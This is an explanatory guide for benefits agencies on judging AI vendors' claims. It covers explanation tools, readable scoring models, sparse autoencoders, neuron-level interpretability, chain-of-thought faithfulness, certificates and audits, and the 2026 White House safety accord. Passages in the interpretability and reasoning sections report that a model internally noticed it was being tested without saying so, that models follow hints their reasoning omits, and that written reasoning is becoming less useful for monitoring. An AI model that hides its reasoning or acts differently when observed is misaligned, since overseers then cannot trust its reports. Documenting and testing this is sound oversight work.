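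All four tests assume that the vendor is acting in good faith. But people can deliberately make explanations misleading to make a discriminatory model look fair, according to Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Whether caseworkers decide better

The last test is the most expensive and probably the most important. A faithful explanation is of little use to a benefits agency if its caseworkers make the same decisions without it, and it may do harm if it leads them to accept the model's mistakes.

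Research so far gives vendors little reason to assume that explanations help users. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy was 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but their confidence rose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutral written explanations led people to follow the AI's predictions more often, with no measurable gain in accuracy. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) had 288 people decide on loan requests and found that lists of important features did not make them more accurate than other forms of AI help.

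Some evidence, however, shows that explanations can help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed good AI advice and overruled bad advice. Adding explanations raised that share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and people did not become measurably worse at overruling bad advice. An agency wouldn't notice a gain this small without a careful trial.

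*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) offers a design governments can copy. The study tested a chatbot's suggestions, not explanations, but its participants were 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult questions about food-aid rules, whose answers experts had already agreed on. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right. Those who saw suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher.

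The researchers also planted wrong suggestions. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. An ordinary trial of a good chatbot would include few wrong suggestions, so it might miss this effect. One author works for a company that developed a chatbot for these caseworkers, although the experiment used scripted suggestions instead of the live product.

An agency could test explanations in the same way by randomly assigning its caseworkers to see the file alone, the file with the model's score, or the file with the score and the explanation. Comparing the last two groups would show what the explanation adds. The test should include some wrong scores, and the agency should report results for right and wrong scores separately, because an explanation that makes caseworkers agree with the model more often will look helpful whenever the model is right.

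The trial may need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 73%, an agency needs about 3,500 decisions per group. If each caseworker decides 45 cases, that requires nearly 80 caseworkers per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. A small agency could share the trial with others that use the same product, or decide in advance to pay only for an improvement large enough for a smaller trial to detect.

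The agency could also add a group that sees the score and a link to the relevant records, such as the wage data that contradict the family's form. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people overwhelmingly rated the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Their ratings may not match how well they decided. If caseworkers decide as well with the records as with the explanation, the agency may not need to buy the explanation tool.

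## Testing glass-box models and tools that look inside language models

An agency that buys a model people can read in full doesn't need a separate tool to explain it. Sellers call such a model a "glass box", but they also use the term for two products that reveal much less.

| Product | What it can show at best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model, such as a points table | The whole calculation behind every result | Whether the calculation is accurate or fair |
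| A simple copy that imitates an opaque model | What the opaque model usually does | Why the opaque model flagged a particular person |
| A tool that labels a language model's internal activity | Some of the concepts active when the model wrote an answer, and whether altering them alters the answer | Whether the labels are right, and what they miss |

### Models that people can read

The smallest glass-box models fit on a card. Suppose an agency uses this table, with invented points, to decide which food-aid cases a caseworker should check:

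| Fact about the household | Points |
|---|---|
| Wage records exceed the reported income | 4 |
| Address does not match state records | 2 |
| Income changed in the past three months | 2 |
| Rent receipt is missing | 1 |
| More than one person earns wages | 1 |

The agency checks every household with 5 points or more. A family with an income mismatch, an address mismatch and no rent receipt has 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points. Correcting the income would lower its score to 3 and avoid the check, but correcting only the address would leave it at 5, which still triggers one. Each fact adds the same number of points whatever else is in the file, so nobody has to choose between competing measures of its importance.

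Five yes-or-no facts can combine in only 32 ways, so the agency can also inspect the whole policy before using it. This table flags 18 of the 32 combinations, including every one that has an income mismatch and at least one other fact. An official who thinks a second wage earner shouldn't help trigger a check on a family can see that it does and delete that line from the table.

A short decision tree is just as easy to follow. Additive models replace the points with curves. One popular type, the explainable boosting machine, learns a separate curve for each input. For example, a curve might add more to the score as the gap between wage records and reported income grows. The model can also include some pairs of inputs, drawn as grids. A single curve is easy to read, but few people could keep track of 315, the number of inputs in Rotterdam's fraud model.

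The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. She argued that a simplified explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the same as the model. The reader usually can't tell where the errors are. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use.

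How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the task. The loss is often small for records laid out in rows and columns, like most benefits files, but no points table could summarize a medical record. Some officials also worry that applicants will game a table they have read. That is a real risk for facts that people can misreport, but an applicant who sends in a missing rent receipt to take a point off their score has done what the agency wanted. A readable model can still be unfair, and caseworkers who accept a chatbot's wrong suggestions may accept a wrong total too.

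Rudin's argument seems to me a strong starting point for benefits screening, and an agency can test it by asking bidders to submit a readable model alongside any opaque one and running both on the same held-out cases. If the opaque model catches 82 of every 100 errors and the readable one 80, with equally many false alarms, the agency has little reason to accept the opaque one. If the readable one catches only 60, the choice is harder, but the agency at least knows how many more errors it would miss by choosing the readable model.

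### Checks on a readable model

The model a vendor presents may not be the one in service. To check, the agency can draw 300 live cases at random, calculate each score from the published table and compare it with the system's score. If all 300 match, the system probably deviates from the table in fewer than 1% of cases. A mismatch may come from a later version, a hidden override or a second model that adjusts the total.

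The inputs also need to be readable. A model can show a clear line such as "identity risk is high: 3 points" even when the identity rating comes from another company's opaque model. The agency should get a definition, a source and an error rate for each input, and test any input that is itself a prediction as a separate claim.

Finally, the reported accuracy must come from testing the readable model itself. A vendor might derive a points table from a larger model but report the larger model's accuracy, or test the table before rounding the points to whole numbers. The agency should test the exact table that staff will use.

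### Copies of opaque models

Some vendors use an opaque model but show buyers a simpler model trained to imitate it. The simpler model may imitate the original on all cases, as a short decision tree can, or only on cases similar to one applicant's, as in LIME.

The basic test is to run the original and the copy on new cases and count how often they agree. The correct answers don't matter, since a good copy reproduces the original's mistakes. Suppose the original flags 500 of 10,000 cases and the copy flags 480, with 380 in common. They agree on 9,780 cases, or 97.8%, but a copy that flagged nobody would still agree on 95%. This copy reproduces only 76% of the original's flags, so it can't explain why the original flagged the other 120 families. It also gives reasons for flagging 100 families that the original passed.

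The agency should therefore measure agreement separately for flagged cases, cases near the threshold and each group of applicants. Copies tend to do worst on unusual households, because the training data contains few of them.

Two models can also produce the same results using different information. If most people in certain districts were born abroad, a copy that uses the district could reproduce the flags of an original that uses nationality. The vendor could then truthfully show the agency a tree that doesn't mention nationality. A tester can catch this by changing only the nationality in a few hundred files and running both models. If the original's scores change and the copy's don't, the original uses nationality in a way that the copy doesn't show.

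If a copy passes all these tests, the agency should ask why it can't use the copy instead of the original. The results would be nearly the same, and the explanations would be exact.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Nobody can reduce a large language model to a points table, so vendors and researchers try to label what happens inside it. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its layers then produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and produces 2,304 numbers per token at each point researchers usually study.

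These numbers mean little on their own. Meaning is also hard to find in single neurons, the small units within a layer that respond to certain inputs, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things, according to Anthropic (2023). One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular theory was that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread across many of them.

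A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those patterns:

1. Developers run the language model on a large amount of text and collect its activations.
2. An encoder converts each list of activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero. For Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 numbers might become 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active for a typical token.
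3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of 2,304 numbers, and the decoder multiplies each pattern by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. In symbols, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where x is the original list, z is a feature's strength and d is its pattern.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt list is close to the original while few features are active.
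5. Another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "legal terms".

A product can then list the labeled features active during an answer, or let users turn a feature up or down and see how the answer changes. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced a desktop tool of this kind. By February 2026 the company had deprecated the demonstration and the interface for outside software, so a buyer should also ask how long a vendor will support such a tool.

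Steps 1 to 4 don't reward the autoencoder for finding concepts that people would recognize. Developers hope that such concepts emerge when only a few features can be active at once, and they need to test whether they have.

### What random versions score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests could distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that had learned very little. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, so they could check how many each autoencoder found. In the more realistic of two set-ups, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of the patterns, and the best found 43%. Yet all four rebuilt the activations well, accounting for about 71% of their variation. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity accurately without finding the concepts behind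 it.

Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, so the researchers built random baselines, which are versions with a crucial part fixed at or near random values. One kept the decoder's patterns random. Another kept the encoder random, so chance decided which kinds of text activated each feature. A third let the decoder's patterns turn only slightly from their random starting points. Training adjusted everything else as usual.

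They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on three tests:

- Interpretability: a language model reads a feature's label and guesses which of 100 passages activate the feature. Half of them do.
- Probing: the tester picks the feature that best indicates some property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, and measures how accurately it does so. Guessing would score 0.50.
- Editing: the tester replaces features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people there speak.

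| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random column shows the best results, which came from different versions. For one autoencoder design, one version scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while another scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. The second version was the least random, since its patterns could turn by up to 37 degrees. Across two language models and several designs, trained autoencoders did significantly better than the random versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, but a score of 0.90 is weak evidence of that when a largely random version scores 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders.

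Random baselines are older than these tools. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested software that highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. When they replaced the classifier's learned settings with random ones, some methods produced almost the same highlights, which meant those highlights reflected the picture more than the classifier.

A government can ask for the same check on any tool sold as a way to look inside a model. The vendor runs a random version of the tool through the tests behind the advertised score and reports both results. This needn't take much computing time, since each autoencoder in the 2026 study took about 12 hours to train on a single chip, although larger models would take longer.

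### Why interpretability scores are unreliable

A vendor may say that its tool scores higher than a rival's. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such scores depend on the tool. The study varied the test text, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did, on all four measures and both language models in the study. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but on three of the measures, the ten clearest features from different random samples overlapped about as much as chance would predict. The ten best features a vendor demonstrates may therefore have ranked highest by chance.

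In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from the standard set of tests and advised against using two of them at all. One of those two gave autoencoders worse scores the longer they trained. The best of the six used 113 datasets, while an older version of the same test used 5.

Chanin also estimated how much two single runs must differ before the gap is likely to be real. For an autoencoder on the same model and layer as in the table above, the threshold was about 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one feature. By that rough standard, the gap of 0.03 between trained and random versions is probably real for interpretability but could be noise for probing.

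A more basic problem is that a test's scores may not depend on the labels it is supposed to judge. In one common format, a language model reads a feature's label and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that in one public collection the software that built the test marked more tokens in the wrong examples (3.6 on average) than in the right ones (1.9). A rule that only counted marks scored 0.969, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. That rule had an advantage because Chen supplied it with the number of marks in the wrong examples, but a rule without that information still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features, 0.902 to 0.844.

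Chen did not find that published rankings of features or tools were wrong, and the labels did carry some information. On passages without these cues, predictions from the real labels had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' actual activity, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels. An agency can copy this test by having the vendor swap the labels among features at random and run the scoring again. If the score barely falls, it is almost no evidence that the labels are accurate.

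### Evidence that neurons are readable

Other researchers now doubt that a second network is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as compactly using its own neurons as using autoencoder features.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weak activity to count and what qualifies as one job.

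A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for a related model. The researchers used written descriptions of neurons to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and were right 95% of the time. The passages were compared with random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. The researchers accept that some neurons mix concepts.

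Researchers in Anthropic's program for fellows reached a similar view by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases.

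These findings give good reason to expect better tools, but they don't yet give a caseworker a readable explanation of an answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, software would have to condense hundreds of thousands of labels into a few sentences, and the agency would have to test that summary. The study did not test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

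For now, tools that look inside language models seem more useful to specialists looking for problems than to officials who must justify a decision. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task. The neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviors in altered models.

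*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a language model's internal activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and another tries to rebuild them from the description alone. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Training doesn't explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. An agency should expect a vendor that relies on such a tool to confirm its findings in the same way.

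All these tools need a model's activations. An agency can get them from a model it runs itself, but companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't normally provide them.

The leading research teams have also lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). A vendor that promises full transparency for a large language model is therefore claiming more than these teams do.

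### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a vendor may offer this text as the explanation for the answer. The text is easy to read, but the model may have reached its answer in another way.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes the evidence on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. When researchers put a hint in a question, models often followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some models also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, as with a long calculation. A model may not need written reasoning to decide a simple benefits case, so its reasoning there may be less faithful.

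*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual steps in the reasoning of 16 leading models. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. Some models had a much higher share, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 54% on math problems. A reader therefore can't assume that an answer depended on a given step, although an unnecessary step isn't always false, since a model may have several routes to the same answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models could appear faithful while omitting key factors, and some model families were much easier to monitor than others.

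The problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agency can test a model's written reasoning without access to the model's internals. One method, which *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes in general form, is to change the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning. If the stated reason for refusing a family is that its income is too high, the tester lowers the income below the limit and runs the case again. If the model still refuses the family for the same stated reason, that reason was wrong or incomplete.

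The tester can find influences that the reasoning leaves out by adding something to the files that shouldn't matter. Suppose the agency takes 200 files that the model approved and adds the note "a previous reviewer thought this family was ineligible" to each. If 50 results change to refusals and the note appears in the reasoning for only 10 of them, the other 40 families would receive reasons that omit what changed the result. The tester should run each file several times with and without the note, because the model's answers can vary by chance.

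Staff shouldn't copy a model's reasoning into a refusal notice until the model has passed both tests on the agency's own cases. They can use that reasoning as a list of things to check in the file, and base the notice on what they find there.

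## Judging audit frameworks, certificates and auditors' qualifications

An agency that can't test a product itself often relies on a certificate, an audit report or a completed checklist from someone else. These are also claims, and their value depends on what the issuer examined, which criteria it used and whether anyone has checked the issuer.

### What each credential covers

Vendors tend to list their credentials side by side, although they concern different things:

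| Credential | What the issuer examined | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | How an organization runs its AI work, including its policies, risk assessments and internal checks | Whether any of its products works |
| Process certification | A method that an assessor uses, such as a bias audit | Whether the assessor applied it well to this product |
| Product test or certificate | One version of one system, against stated criteria | How other versions behave, or how this one handles the agency's cases |
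| Personal qualification | One person's knowledge and experience | Whether that person did the audit and got enough access |
| Accreditation | The competence and impartiality of a body that certifies, tests or inspects | Whether a particular certificate or test result is right |

A product certificate would be the most useful of these to a benefits agency, but is hard to find. DSIT left product certification out of its roadmap and mentions a regime for it only as a future possibility.

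The British Standards Institution's algorithm-auditing service examines individual systems and, according to DSIT, uses ISO/IEC 24027 to standardize how it measures bias. That document is a 2021 technical report, a type of ISO publication that gives information but sets no requirements. If a vendor cites it, the agency learns something about how the assessor measured bias, but not how much bias the assessor would have accepted.

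### Following a certificate up the chain

If a vendor offers a management-system certificate, it will most likely be for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. An official can trace such a certificate in a few steps. The answers in this example are invented.

| Question | Answer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| What is in scope? | "Development of analytics software at the Austin office" | Whether that office makes the screening tool, and who runs the tool after installation |
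| Which standard? | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The vendor's "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it adopted and its reasons for leaving others out |
| Who issued it? | A commercial certification company | The company's register, to confirm that the certificate is still valid |
| Who accredited the issuer? | A national accreditation body | Whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 or only other subjects, such as information security |
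| Which rules must the issuer follow? | ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Whether the accreditation body has assessed the issuer against this standard |

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organizations that audit and certify AI management systems, in addition to the general rules for certifiers. It is newer than ISO/IEC 42001, so some companies began issuing certificates before it existed. Accreditation for this work is also recent, and DSIT reported in September 2025 that UKAS was still piloting it. UKAS's search service, CertCheck, helps buyers find accredited certifiers.

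An unaccredited certificate may still be based on careful work, but the agency has no outside evidence of this and would have to examine the issuer's methods itself.

Even a certificate that passes all these checks doesn't show that the product is accurate. The vendor's policy might require staff to measure the screening tool's false alarms every quarter, record the figure and have a manager approve it. Last quarter, 85 of every 100 households the tool flagged had no error in their case. Staff recorded this, the manager approved it, and the vendor scheduled improvements. An auditor who checks whether the vendor follows its policy will find that it does.

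ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to set objectives and assess its risks, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for benefits software. A competitor whose tool is wrong about only 30 of every 100 flagged households could therefore hold the same certificate.

The certificate is still useful because it suggests that the vendor has people responsible for AI risks and keeps records of changes, both of which will matter to the agency when the model is updated. An agency scoring bids could reasonably give points for the certificate under "vendor management" and none under "accuracy" or "safety".

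### Questions for any framework

If a framework sets no pass marks, its user has to decide what counts as good enough. That can be sensible, because the right limit depends on who gets hurt by a mistake, but the vendor shouldn't set that limit. Chile's 2022 procurement guidance, described in *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), is a good model. It makes the public buyer, rather than the vendor, responsible for determining suitable fairness measures and evaluating them.

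If the framework ends in a verdict, the agency should find out how often applicants fail. A certifier that has never refused anyone might have unusually good applicants, or weak ones might drop out before the verdict, so the number of applicants that started is as useful as the number that passed.

Two auditors who separately assess the same system should also reach the same result. A framework's owner can test this by giving both the same files, but some of their agreement will be due to chance. If each auditor passes 90% of systems, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 86% is therefore less than a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The audited products should give consistent results too. Kaye and Dixon cite an audit of two systems that claimed to predict job applicants' personalities, which found their results too unstable for either to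 count as a valid test.

Consistent auditors can all miss the same fault, so the framework should also have a record of finding known faults. An agency can check this cheaply by applying the framework to an old failure. For example, a framework that limited only the overall rate of false matches might have passed the UK police's old facial recognition software, even though the software's rate was much higher for Black women. The agency can also plant several faults in a copy of a system and count how many the auditor finds.

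Finally, somebody has to keep the framework up to date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A checklist written for risk scores may not mention software that can act on its own. Kaye and Dixon recommend that every tool come with a label listing its developer, its funders, its release date, the results of any validation and when not to use it. An agency could ask for the same information before adopting a framework.

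### Three current offers

AI Verify is a testing framework and software package that Singapore's government launched in 2022. It combines technical tests with questions about an organization's processes. Its makers have said that it doesn't set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. One component of the software uses SHAP, the tool that divides credit for a score among the facts in a case, so an agency that runs it still has to choose a suitable reference profile.

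AIUC-1 is a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offer from AIUC and the AICPA, the US accountants' association, that pairs the certificate with a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls over matters such as security. Assessors repeat the combined offer's technical testing every quarter, which is an advantage over an annual certificate because the agent may change several times within a year. Desai calls the offer promising, but runs a company that sells AI assurance.

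The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organizations use it voluntarily and decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate.

| Question | AI Verify | AIUC-1 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it set pass marks? | No, the user interprets the results | Ask for the limits behind the certificate | No |
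| Can a system fail? | It can score badly, but there is no approval to refuse | Yes in principle, because an assessor can refuse the certificate | No |
| Would two auditors agree? | Probably on the technical tests, if they use the same data and settings, and less surely on the process questions | Ask for cases that two teams assessed separately | Not necessarily, because each may set a different risk tolerance |
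| Does it find known faults? | An agency can run it on a model with planted faults | Ask for results on agents with planted faults | Only if the user chooses tests that would find them |
| Who maintains it? | The AI Verify Foundation, set up by Singapore's government | AIUC | NIST |

The NIST framework can help an agency organize its questions, and AI Verify can help it run some of the tests. Neither supports a vendor's claim to be "certified safe". A vendor that says it "aligns with NIST" has usually assessed itself, so the agency should ask for the assessment and check that it includes measurements. AIUC-1 could support a stronger claim, but only about the AI agent, version and risks that the assessors tested.

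### The study behind the 38% figure

DSIT cites a 38% figure for potentially harmful AI governance tools from Kaye and Dixon's study for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, but the figure means much less than DSIT's wording suggests.

Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 frameworks, toolkits and related documents, mostly from governments and international organizations, and found that 18 fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18 (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers had criticized. These methods were the explanation tools SHAP and LIME and the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring under which a group's selection rate may signal discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate.

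The appendix to Kaye and Dixon's study shows how little it took to be counted:

- AI Verify has SHAP built into its software.
- Chile's standard bidding terms mention that LIME could be used to explain a model.
- A GAO framework names a toolkit called AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance. One algorithm in that toolkit draws on a paper that uses the 80% threshold.
- Singapore's monetary authority says that SHAP or LIME could be used, but warns that such techniques may themselves introduce bias.
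- The OECD's entire catalog counts as one tool, although 15 of its entries include a criticized method.

The study did not measure whether any of the 18 tools had harmed anyone. A tool's mention of SHAP is weak evidence that the tool is faulty, because SHAP can be useful or misleading depending on what its user wants to know. Whether the four-fifths rule is suitable also depends on its use, since a threshold designed for US hiring may make little sense for a disease-screening tool.

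DSIT was wrong to treat the figure as an estimate for the whole market, because the sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample, 7 out of 18 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 20% and 61%. The sample also included few commercial products, which are what most vendors offer, and the research ended in October 2023.

Kaye and Dixon's broader point is better supported. Governments were recommending methods to other organizations without always saying when those methods were unsuitable, and only some publishers had assessed the quality of their tools. The five questions above therefore still need answers when a framework carries a government logo.

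### Who is qualified to audit

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It decided to begin with the professionals, mainly because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other two.

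Process certification needs agreed technical standards, but many of those for AI are new and not yet widely adopted. Certifying a method too early could wrongly suggest that experts agree on it, and could make it harder for firms to improve it. Certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, a cybersecurity certification scheme, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the expense.

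Missing standards are a problem for accreditation too, and assurance firms do such varied work that one set of requirements would be hard to write. DSIT thought the most feasible near-term step might be to certify the firms' own management systems. But a buyer would learn as little about an auditor's findings from that certificate as they learn about a product from a certificate for its vendor's management system.

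Starting with auditors' qualifications has drawbacks too. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use. DSIT found the quality of existing qualifications difficult to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organization issues any of them. A good qualification also can't help an auditor without access to the model. DSIT's choice makes sense as a way to build an industry, but it will take time to help agencies that are evaluating bids.

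The consortium that DSIT promised started work in June 2026. According to techUK, which leads its industry advisory group, it has three tasks for its first year:

- write a voluntary code of ethics for people who do AI assurance
- describe the skills that different assurance roles need
- map the information that assurance providers need from their clients

These tasks are meant to prepare for a professional certification scheme, probably starting with auditors. The first year runs until about June 2027, so agencies can't yet ask auditors for the consortium's certificate. The third task may be the most useful to agencies, because a published list of what an auditor needs to see would help them spot audits in which the auditor saw too little.

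The chair is BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it offers its own certificate in building AI ethically. Its experience is relevant, but it could gain from a scheme that requires more certificates.

For now, an agency has to judge auditors by their work. It can ask who will do the audit, what each person has audited before and which parts they will subcontract. The Turing research suggests looking for a mix of expertise. All audit roles need knowledge of AI risks, the relevant law and the sector in question, while technical assessments also require a deep understanding of complex models. An anonymized report from a past audit in which the team found a serious problem is probably better evidence than a list of qualifications. If the audit is important enough, the agency can also test the candidates on a small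 practice system with planted faults.

### The White House accord

The largest American AI companies are about to hire auditors without any agreed definition of who qualifies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a two-page accord on safety. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

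1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the response.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

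The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the White House published a set of them, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
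| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

An audit compares something with stated criteria, so it is odd that a company can hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The company sets those standards itself, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

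Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, keep the audit's scope narrow and receive a favorable report. The promise doesn't commit a company to even the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels described earlier.

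Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that favored accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary that also calls for rules for auditors, argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. That protection would serve a commercial interest as well as a public one. The criticism still seems right, because nothing in the published commitments fills the gap. Desai also warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers, which is not the most self-serving position Desai could take.

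Critics who don't sell audits have mostly questioned self-policing instead. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NPR that he was skeptical of relying on it so heavily. Alex Pascal, who directs a research center on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. On that view, defining a qualified auditor would help only a little if companies could ignore the auditor's findings.

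Agencies may start to see the accord cited in sales material next year, since several signatories sell to the government. A vendor that says an independent auditor has reviewed its safety controls should be able to name the auditor and provide the audit's scope, criteria, exclusions and main findings. The agency should also ask who chose and paid the auditor.

### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

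A company can't drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient, as it could with the accord, and annual audits can show whether last year's problems remain. But the first audits are more than a year away, and a legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't make the auditor competent. California's September law addresses auditor competence by setting up certification for organizations that review AI systems.

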